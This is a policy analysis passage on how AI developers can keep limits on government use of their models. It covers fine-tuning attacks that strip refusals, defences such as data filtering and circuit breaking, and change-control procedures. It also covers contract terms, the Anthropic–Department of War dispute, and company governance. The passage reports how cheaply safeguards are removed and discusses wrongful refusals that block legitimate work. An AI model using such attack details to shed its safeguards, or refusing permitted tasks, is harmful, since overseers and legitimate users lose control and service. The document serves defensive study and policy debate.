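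The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After tuning, one defence reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. These defences might therefore help when a contractor's data happens to include a few harmful examples, but they would probably not stop an agency that set out to remove the safeguards.

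Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion were about as vulnerable. *TamperBench* tested only refusals, so it does not directly test Tamirisa and colleagues' claims about restricting knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining has held up better against retraining. A model trained to refuse questions about a pathogen may still know the answers, so retraining only has to stop it from refusing. If the model never learned the subject, whoever retrains it has to find accurate texts and teach it the subject.

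O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning their models on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models' scores on the missing biology did not improve. "Circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a harmful subject, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that researchers needed as few as ten unrelated fine-tuning examples to undo leading methods for making a trained model forget.

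The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in training. But developers can't apply it to a finished model, so they have to choose what to remove before they know what future customers will want.

A government would have enough computing power to attack this protection, since the longest attack in these experiments took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The shortage of good training texts is a bigger obstacle, but a defence ministry with its own biodefence laboratories may already have them. O'Brien and colleagues also found that circuit breaking helped filtered models resist using dangerous facts that a user supplied, but no combination of defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents used together.

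These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions about biology, so they don't show how well filtering would work on the much larger models that governments buy. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences. They add that researchers have not worked out which training texts produce which abilities.

That gap matters less for surveillance, because filtering would hardly help there even if researchers closed it. To build a profile of a protester from phone records, a model has to read tables, match names, put events in order and write a summary. Checking expense claims takes the same skills. A model trained without any documents about surveillance could still do the work, and removing the skills would ruin the product. Much the same applies to autonomous weapons, since recognising a vehicle in a video is also an ordinary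 skill.

Filtering training data also does not reliably make a model less willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Anthropic therefore has to enforce its two limits mainly through contracts, custody of the weights, classifiers and monitoring.

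### The military's objection

Every measure that gives a developer real control can also leave users without the model's help when they need it. Suppose a patrol under fire uses a hosted model to translate enemy radio messages, and a classifier wrongly flags talk of explosives as a request to make them and blocks the translation. The patrol would also lose the translation if the developer had suspended the account over a suspected breach elsewhere in the army, or if the connection to the developer's servers had failed.

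Wei and Shu (2026) develop this objection in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They argue that even a supplier that means no harm can shape what an army can do through refusals, updates and the threat of withdrawal. Officers may be unable to find out why a model refused a request, and over time they may adjust their plans to suit the supplier's rules. Having a human approve every decision does not solve this if the supplier has already determined which options the human sees.

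Grogan (2026) argues for open weights in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* because a vendor cannot take back a model that the government already holds. He is right, but a private copy on an isolated network also prevents the vendor from withdrawing the model, without giving the weights to everyone else. Either way, the government has to maintain the model itself or depend on someone else for the next one.

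Wei and Shu would instead put state-owned software between the models and the people who act on their output. It would choose which model handles each task, keep the logs, apply the state's rules and require a person to authorise serious actions. All models would have to use a common output format so the military could replace one with another. Planners would also prepare a reduced way of working in case no suitable model was available. Wei and Shu propose testing any military system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

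Their paper reports no experiments and withholds details of how the design works, so nobody can yet judge how well it would work. They also want the state to control refusals and limits on use, which a developer with firm limits could not fully accept. Replaceable models are easier to agree on. A developer can keep its limits, and the military can turn to another supplier for tasks those limits exclude. The developer loses bargaining power, but its refusal is less likely to leave soldiers without a working system.

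### Remedies that could serve both sides

A developer can promise not to shut down a system in use. On an isolated network, this promise gives up little, because the developer cannot shut the system down there, and it can still decline to renew the contract or supply the next version. On a hosted service, the promise is a concession, because the developer might have to let a breach continue. The two sides could agree that the developer must give notice before suspending service, with immediate suspension allowed only for the unit responsible and only for uses that the contract clearly forbids.

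The developer and the government can also agree to freeze the model, so that the government tests one version and keeps it until both sides approve another. This protects the military from unexpected changes, and signatures and attestation give the developer some chance of noticing if the government retrains its copy. But a frozen model keeps any faults that the developer discovers later, so the agreement needs an end date, a duty to report serious faults, and a way to return to the old version if its replacement performs badly.

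The developer can also disclose every restriction before the military relies on the model, including the contract terms, the system instructions and what each classifier blocks. It might share the exact classifier settings only with the military's testers, because users who knew them could find it easier to get round the filters. Trained refusals are harder to disclose, since even the developer finds many of them only through testing. The developer can report how often the model refuses different kinds of military task and let the military run its own tests. Those tests would give commanders a reasonable idea of what to expect, though some refusals would still surprise them.

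Anthropic says its arrangement with the Department already had several of these features, including frozen versions and no remote shut-off. It also proposed contract language disavowing any "operational veto". In court, it suggested that the Department could have set acceptance criteria for the model or placed controls on particular missions instead of excluding the company. These assurances address the fear that a supplier will interfere during an operation, but they did not settle the dispute because the Department also wanted permission for uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

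## How should a requested modification be reviewed and approved?

An agreement to freeze a model until both sides approve a new version only works if they have a way to decide. Engineers use a procedure called change control, in which they must describe a change, test it, get it approved and record it before modifying the system.

### Change control in engineering

The explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England, which killed 28 people in 1974, shows what can happen without change control. Staff had found a crack in one of six reactors, so they removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe, which failed about two months later. They had sketched the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody had calculated how the pressure inside would bend it, and the plant had no qualified mechanical engineer at the time.

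For an AI model, change control would go roughly like this:

1. Both sides choose a baseline, which is one tested version with all its files and test results.
2. The requester writes down what should change, why, and what must stay the same.
3. Engineers work out what else the change could affect.
4. Testers check the new behaviour and repeat the old tests.
5. Someone who did not ask for the change and does not benefit from it approves or rejects it.
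6. A small group of users gets the new version first.
7. The old version stays ready, and both sides agree beforehand which failures would bring it back.
8. A permanent record lists the request, the results, the decision and who made it, including for changes they rejected.

The third step is much harder for a model than for a chemical plant, where an engineer can trace which pipes a new pump connects to. Nobody can list every behaviour that fine-tuning will alter, so the tests also have to cover limits that nobody asked to change. Reversing a change is easier for a model, because the operator can reload the old files.

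### When does a change need a fresh review?

A full review of every small update would take too long, so regulators define which changes need one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the device's intended use. This is a heavy burden for a manufacturer that retrains its software every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can instead describe its planned changes in advance, along with how it will develop, test and introduce them and what effects it expects. If the FDA accepts this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the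 guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 95 per cent of strokes. The plan would not cover an update that left it finding only 93 per cent, or one that taught it to look for tumours, which is a new use.

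The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Once the high-risk rules take effect, any "substantial modification" to such a system will require a new conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A customer that makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

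The Act treats general-purpose models, such as Claude, separately. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The computing threshold is a poor test of whether safeguards have changed, because researchers have removed most of a model's refusals with as few as 100 training examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

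The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a police force used the same document-analysis system in a criminal investigation, the exclusion would not apply.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review to go through it again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially and the change takes the weapon outside the earlier approval. Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also requires senior review, unless the new weapon falls within one of the directive's exemptions.

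Smaller changes still require testing. After a weapon's first operational tests, the military must check that any further change has not degraded "critical safety features" and look for new ways the weapon might behave. A developer could apply the same rule to a model's refusals.

Officials have wide discretion over what counts as "substantially." In 2019, seven years after the Department issued the first version of the directive, a spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet required senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Perhaps few weapons qualified, but the review provides no protection if no weapon has to undergo it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days, so these triggers may already have changed.

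The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a model that summarises intercepted messages. The EU's exclusion also applies to such a model if it is used purely for national security. Any duty to review changes to the model would therefore have to come mainly from the agency's own rules or its contract with the developer.

### What should the contract require?

The developer and the agency should first settle who may retrain the model. A contract could reserve retraining for the developer while letting the agency rewrite system instructions freely. OpenAI says it supplies the Department only with safety-trained models, which is close to such a term, but the contract language it has published does not clearly reserve retraining for OpenAI. The Department's general software policy favours more government control. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software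 Policy* reports that contracts must give the Department enough intellectual property and data rights to maintain and modify its software. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a model's weights, but a contracting officer could cite it when asking for them.

The contract also needs to specify whose approval a change requires. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives the developer no matching right to approve the government's changes. The General Services Administration's standard clause requires contractors only to give notice of harmful changes. Google has reportedly agreed to help adjust its filters on request.

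A joint-approval term would require both the supplier and the state to approve any change to the weights or classifiers in writing, and would keep the existing version in use if they disagreed. No such term appears in what OpenAI, Google or the General Services Administration has published, or in what journalists have reported. Joint approval would stop the supplier from imposing an update, but it would also deny the state the sole control that Wei and Shu recommend over when to upgrade a model, when to go back to an old version and how refusals work.

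The Department would probably call this another veto. The developer could reply that it has a say only over changes to its product, not over operations, since the agency can keep running the approved version. That reply holds as long as the approved version does the job. If that version refuses urgent work, withholding approval for a fix has much the same effect on a commander as forbidding the work.

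The parties should agree on the tests before anyone requests a change. The contract could name the baseline version, describe the test sets and set the pass marks, so that neither side can change them after seeing the results. The Department already runs its own tests on new versions of Claude, but tests that bind both sides are still a proposal.

Audit rights also mostly favour the government. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that AI services the Department uses to write software must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use. The same policy requires teams to record the models and versions they use. To check on the government, a developer would need a security-cleared auditor, chosen by both sides, who could inspect the classified network. The auditor could compare the running version with the approved one and read a sample of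 the logs, then give the developer a short unclassified report on whether the versions matched, whether the agency had run the required tests, and how many breaches of each limit the auditor found.

Altered copies of a model can outlast the purpose they were made for. The General Services Administration's clause requires the contractor, but not the government, to delete custom weights, and the White House memorandum says that agencies should share customised AI across the national security enterprise where possible. A model that one unit altered to read militia messages could therefore end up with an agency that investigates people in the United States. A contract could require a list of every copy, a new review before another agency receives one, and proof of deletion when the approved use ends. These terms are proposals, and the first two would slow the sharing that the White House wants.

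Finally, the contract should specify how the two sides can end it. Six months was not enough for the Department to remove Claude, so the contract could keep the last jointly approved version running for a longer fixed period, perhaps a year. During that period, the developer could not withdraw the model and the agency could not retrain it. In a loosely similar way, the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets them grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it.

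### A request from start to finish

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to analyse foreign messages, but the model keeps refusing those that describe violence. Engineers have ruled out the system instructions and the classifiers as the cause, so the refusal comes from the model's training. The model runs on the agency's network, but only the developer may retrain it. The figures in this example are invented.

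The agency first asks the developer to make the model "stop refusing violent content". The developer sends this back because it would also cover a request to plan an attack. They agree on narrower wording that says the model should translate or summarize an intercepted message supplied by a user, or list the people, places and dates in it, even if the message describes violence.

The written request also lists four limits that must not change. The model should still refuse to help plan attacks, make weapons, or build profiles of people in the United States. It should also refuse mixed requests, such as one to summarise a militia's ambush plan and then suggest a better position for the gunmen. The model often can't tell where a message came from, so the agency must still use its own access rules to keep Americans' messages out.

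The agency writes 1,000 test requests that resemble its real work and 1,000 harmless ones unrelated to violence. The developer's testers write 1,000 more for each of the four limits. The engineers who retrain the model see none of these requests. They train it on invented messages because real intercepts can't leave the agency's network. Security-cleared staff then run all the tests on that network.

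The original model complied with 20 of the 1,000 requests under each limit, and the two sides set the pass mark at 30 or fewer. If the model's true rate has stayed at 2 per cent, it will fail by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. If the true rate has doubled to 4 per cent, it will pass about 6 per cent of the time. A test with only 100 requests and a pass mark of 3 or fewer would miss that doubling about 43 per cent of the time.

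| Test | Pass mark | Original | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent messages: refused | 30 or fewer | 410 | 6 | 22 |
| Violent messages: answers with a serious error | 4% or less | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Other harmless requests: refused | 15 or fewer | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Planning attacks: complied | 30 or fewer | 20 | 12 | 23 |
| Making weapons: complied | 30 or fewer | 20 | 14 | 19 |
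| Profiling people in the US: complied | 30 or fewer | 20 | 71 | 24 |
| Mixed requests: complied | 30 or fewer | 20 | 16 | 27 |

The reviewers must reject the first attempt because it builds profiles of people in the United States more than three times as often as the original. They must do so even though it is better than the original at everything the agency asked for. It would also pass a test that combined the four limits, because it complied with 113 of the 4,000 requests, or 2.8 per cent.

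The developer looks through the training data and finds many examples in which the model lists where a person went, but none in which it should refuse to. The developer adds some refusals and retrains from the original version. The testers write new requests, because the engineers now know something about the old ones.

The second attempt refuses slightly more violent messages than the first, but it passes every test. It then needs approval from someone at the developer who has no role in sales and someone at the agency who works outside the unit that made the request. Twenty analysts use the new version for two weeks while a cleared reviewer reads a sample of their work. The old version stays available, and the agency will return to it if the new one refuses more than 5 per cent of violent messages or the reviewer finds that it has profiled an American. If neither happens, all the analysts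 get the new version.

The record includes the failed first attempt so that nobody repeats it. The next request will start from the second version, but the pass marks will still be based on the original model. This matters for mixed requests, where compliance rose from 20 to 27. The increase may be due to chance, but another rise of that size would take the model over the limit.

### Urgent requests

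A unit at war may not be able to wait two weeks. The Department has tried to speed up approval for equipment that shoots down or disables drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The armed services must not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

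A model contract could include an emergency route in which testers run a fixed, shorter set of tests overnight and the new version goes only to the unit that needs it. The approval would expire after 30 days unless the full review was complete. Changes that deliberately loosen a named limit would not qualify. Retraining might still take days, so it would often be quicker to give the unit a different model that already does the task.

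The danger of an emergency approval is that officials may keep renewing it. Directive 3000.09 puts no time limit on its waiver of senior review for urgent military needs. Legislative text in the U.S. Congress would require the Department to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, and to explain why it was issued and how long it should last. A contract could require the agency to give the developer a reason and an end date, and could allow only one renewal.

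### Secret uses

Many triggers for a fresh review depend on how a system is used, and a government can change that use without telling the developer. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure. The new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A developer that had approved a model for summarising reports might not learn that the military had begun feeding the model's summaries into such a system.

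A cleared auditor could notice such a change and tell the developer that the use was no longer covered by the approval, without revealing the new use. The developer would then have to decide, without knowing what the new use was, whether to object. Some of the rules may also be secret, because the White House memorandum provides for a classified annex. A developer should at least insist that no secret rule can alter the contract unless one of the developer's own cleared lawyers has read the rule.

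### Reviewers who depend on the customer

An agency that reviews its own requests has an interest in approving them. The working group that advises on autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the military, so all its members, however expert and conscientious they may be, work for the government that wants the weapon.

The Department of Homeland Security has concentrated this power further. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy, but does not need approval from anyone outside the department.

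The developer's reviewers have a similar problem if a large contract depends on their answer. The two sides could share the cost of an outside reviewer, pay for several years in advance and agree that neither can dismiss the reviewer over a decision. But few people have both the technical skill and the clearance, and many who do will want future government work. The government also grants the clearance and can revoke it.

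### A customer that already holds the weights

If the agency can retrain the model itself, it can skip the review procedure. An inspector could use signed versions to detect the change, but only if the agency gave the inspector access to the machine running the retrained model. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but US courts generally award money for a breach by the government rather than order the agency to comply.

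The procedure would then depend on the agency's willingness to follow it, and the best argument for following it is that the agency itself benefits from knowing what it has changed. In the worked example, an agency that retrained the model without the developer would probably have chosen the first attempt, because that version scored better on every test the agency had written.

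## Can a developer hold its position under pressure?

A developer can reject a change through a review procedure, but a government that badly wants the change may threaten it. The developer can then keep negotiating, refuse, sue, withdraw from the work, or comply under protest.

### What each response costs

Negotiating usually costs the least money, and it can continue alongside the other responses, as Anthropic's talks did until the day the company received the designation. But the developer has to make concessions, and a limit is hard to restore once the developer has treated it as negotiable.

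Refusing cost Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $50 million per half-year. That is about 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that the designation could lead to cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

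Anthropic was asking for emergency relief when it made those forecasts, so it had reason to count every loss it could foresee. Less than a week earlier, Amodei had told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. The two statements are compatible because he was describing the designation's legal reach, and nervous customers might leave even if it did not apply to them. Public reports give no itemised total for the contracts Anthropic actually lost.

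Revenue nevertheless grew sharply from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. This growth doesn't show that the dispute attracted customers or did no harm. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts annualised revenue at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the start of June, so the company was already large when the dispute became public. From late March, a court order also blocked several of the government's measures. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute.

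Growth slowed in the third quarter, and the dispute is not an obvious cause of that either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter. He attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'.

A smaller company might not survive the same refusal. Anthropic's five largest customers provided only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than a tenth. A start-up that made half its sales to one ministry could lose that half by refusing the ministry's demands.

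Even Anthropic was vulnerable through its suppliers. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion in non-cancellable commitments by Anthropic for chips and data centres, including $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. Both companies also sell to the military. If Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic had taken full effect, they might have had to choose between the military and Anthropic, which depends on their computers.

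A refusal also encourages the government to find other suppliers. In June the Department announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic will have less bargaining power if it ever returns as a supplier.

Suing can stop the government from punishing a developer for refusing, but it is slow and doesn't bring the customer back. Eight months after Anthropic filed its cases, one designation was still in force.

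When a developer withdraws, the work often continues without it. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that after Google left Project Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over its analysis of drone footage. A developer that withdraws completely also abandons the agency's harmless uses, such as translating manuals.

Complying under protest while asking a court to cancel the order makes sense mainly when defiance could bring criminal penalties. But the government could get a retrained model before the judge rules. The developer could reduce that risk by hosting the retrained model itself and asking the court to order the model's deletion if the developer wins.

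### Why each supplier accepts

Competition makes refusal harder. Suppose a government asks two AI suppliers, A and B, to drop a limit, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in this example are invented, and each pair gives A's gain before B's.

| | B holds | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 100, 100 | 0, 140 |
| A accepts | 140, 0 | 40, 40 |

If two developers both refuse the government's demands, the government still needs a model, so it buys from both on their terms. If only one accepts, that developer gets nearly all the business. If both accept, competition between them lowers the price, and both face objections from their staff and customers.

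If B holds, A gets 140 by accepting and 100 by holding. If B accepts, A gets 40 by accepting and nothing by holding. Accepting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both accept and get 40 each, although each would have got 100 if both had held.

A rule that binds both suppliers changes this. It could ban acceptance or impose a penalty of more than 40. With a penalty of 50, holding is better whatever the rival does. A supplier that accepts gets 90 instead of 140 if its rival holds, and loses 10 instead of gaining 40 if its rival accepts.

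The rule fails if the government can download an open-weight model and remove the limit itself. Suppose that when both suppliers hold, there is a 70 per cent chance that the government will do this and the suppliers will get nothing. Each supplier then gets only 30 on average from holding, less than the 40 it would get if both accepted. The suppliers would have good reason to lobby against the rule, and the rule would often fail to prevent the use. EdgeRunner has already built a military model on an open-weight one from OpenAI. An open model may perform worse than the best closed ones, which gives suppliers some protection, but only for tasks where the difference matters to the government.

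Suppliers that expect to compete repeatedly might hold without any rule. Suppose each supplier holds until the other accepts, then accepts in every later round. If a supplier values each round's income at a fraction *d* of the previous round's, holding is worth 100/(1 − *d*) in total and accepting is worth 140 + 40*d*/(1 − *d*), so holding is at least as good if *d* is 0.4 or more. But each supplier has to know what the other has agreed to, and classified contracts make that difficult.

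OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the breakdown of Anthropic's talks, which fits the game. But the game is too simple in treating the choice as all or nothing, because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" with some written limits. In the game, a developer also gains nothing by holding its position alone, but Anthropic did so and kept its commercial customers, so its gain was well above zero.

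### Can rivals refuse together?

Employees of the competing companies, Google and OpenAI, tried to change the outcome. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to allow their models to be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 200 signatures on 26 February. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Nolan. That is roughly half of 1 per cent of the two companies' combined workforce, though most of Google's staff don't build AI models.

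More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same two limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Dean was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Department.

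In April over 560 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, urged the company to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google signed its classified agreement later that month. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms on 2 March, but outsiders had also criticised its agreement, so it is hard to say how much its staff influenced the change. In 2018, by contrast, employee protests helped persuade Google to leave Maven.

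Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in the Washington case. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the Department had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a national security finding, and that other companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. They reported that contractors often can't tell which parts of their software Claude helped write, and that replacing Claude would take some of them at least six months. The Department had set a 180-day deadline, but they said it was pressing contractors to start within days or weeks.

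The associations had a commercial interest in the case because many of their members use Claude in products they sell to the Department. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic anyway. Companies' objections had more effect on the General Services Administration, which dropped "any lawful purpose" from its draft contract clause.

Companies can legally lobby together for a change like that, but agreeing with each other to refuse a customer is riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had together stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city government raised their pay. In 1978 it had rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

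The leaders of Google and OpenAI would have taken a serious legal risk if they had made a pact to do what the open letter asked. AI companies could argue that they were refusing on principle, not to raise prices, and cite the Supreme Court's 1982 decision protecting a civil rights boycott of white-owned businesses. But those protesters were not rival sellers agreeing on the terms they would offer a customer. Each company can still refuse independently and announce its reasons.

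### Who inside the company can block a deal?

A developer's executives might want to give in even if its founders promised not to. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual corporate structures meant to protect their missions from commercial pressure.

Both are public benefit corporations. Delaware law lets directors of such a company weigh its stated public purpose and the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. If Anthropic's directors give up a profitable defence contract, this status helps them defend the decision against shareholders who object. It doesn't require them to refuse the contract, because they could conclude that helping a democracy defend itself benefits humanity. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the duty to balance these interests, so members of the public can't sue if they think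 the directors gave in too easily. The legal status has had little testing at this scale, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They also cannot directly veto a contract. If management agreed to drop the limit on mass surveillance, the trustees could block the change only by persuading the board or replacing enough directors.

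Holding a position under pressure might be harder for Anthropic than its trustees' board "majority" suggests. The trustees alone choose three of the seven directors, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. They nominate a fourth, but can appoint or remove that director only with the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, large enough majorities of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as still allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

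The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they decide by majority how to cast those votes, so four of them can outvote all public investors combined. This arrangement protects the company's limits only as long as the founders want to keep them. The 2026 dispute did not test the trust's power over management, because Amodei was refusing the Department's terms.

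OpenAI's structure faced a harsher test in November 2023, when the board of its controlling nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not make the decision last. Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned shares pushed back, and Altman returned five days later, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him and were still on the board then left.

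OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee could therefore block an unsafe version made for a government. It is less clear whether the committee could block a contract allowing a new use of a model already released. There was no reported attempt by the foundation to stop OpenAI's agreement with the Department, so the agreement did not publicly test either power.

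Investors without voting control can still pressure a company by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could withstand a good deal of pressure, but its computing commitments are several times that amount. Some investors instead support the company's position, as Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation did when they joined a brief backing Anthropic in the Washington case.

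None of these bodies could lawfully tell a company to ignore a valid government order, so they can only help it refuse when it has a legal choice.

### Refusals that bind the developer too

Anthropic also tries to train some limits into Claude that apply to Anthropic itself. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants Claude to have. It writes there that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

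Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI systems might do their work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping with the most extreme attempts to seize control is one of the few things Claude's constitution forbids absolutely.

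Claude should refuse an executive who asks for help with a coup, but this protects less against the developer than it might seem to. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even when Claude objects to what Anthropic is doing, so a company that controls the weights could train the refusal away. It would need engineers to do this, though, and they might refuse or tell someone.

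The January constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that some specialised models do not fully fit its terms, so Claude Gov may not have all the same refusals.

The customer might well regard such refusals as a defect. Suppose that after a disputed election, a defence ministry asks a model to plan troop movements around the capital. The troops may be there to protect a court that has just ruled on the result, or to intimidate its judges. The model sees only the request and a few documents that the requesters chose. If it wrongly refuses, every copy may refuse at once, whereas the ministry can replace one mistaken officer with another.

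The same training could reassure a government that fears its supplier, because it makes the model less likely to help the supplier's staff seize power. But tests can't rule out a hidden exception for Anthropic, so the government would have to trust that Anthropic had not added one and had trained the refusal properly.

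## Who should set the limits on government use of AI?

Even if a developer can hold its position under pressure, it may not have the right to do so. The Department and its supporters argue that an elected government should decide how it uses AI, while Anthropic and its supporters argue that a developer may keep its own limits. Others want Congress to write the rules.

### The case for the executive

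Unlike a company, a government answers to voters for the wars it fights. If an army loses a battle because its software refused a task, voters can remove the president and Congress can question the defence secretary under oath, but the public cannot remove Anthropic's founders. The state is also legally responsible for what its forces do, whoever supplied the software.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its chief legal officer writes in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O’Neill, 2026) that "operational control can’t rest with a private permission structure". AFPI's argument depends on how much the military relies on the company. It argues that a company that presents itself as indispensable and becomes part of military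 systems takes on responsibilities along with the benefits.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but objects to one that takes the business and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations". But a company that states its limits in the contract has openly declined part of the business, and it isn't obvious why that is worse than declining all of it. AFPI's best answer is probably that officers who have built their plans around a model can't renegotiate during an operation. That is a fair point, though the Department bought Claude with the limits already in place.

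Wei and Shu's "decision sovereignty" proposal makes the case for state control more precise. They define the term as a state's or military institution's authority over six parts of a decision that AI supports. The last column of the table below applies their list to a developer's limits on use.

| Part of the decision | What the state controls | Conflict with a developer's limits? |
|---|---|---|
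| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | No |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles each task | No |
| Version | When to upgrade, freeze or replace a model | Only if the developer can force or withdraw a version |
| Constraints | Refusals, permitted uses and when to escalate | Yes |
| Audit | Logs and records that explain an output | Only if the developer withholds them |
| Action | Final approval, especially for lethal force | No |

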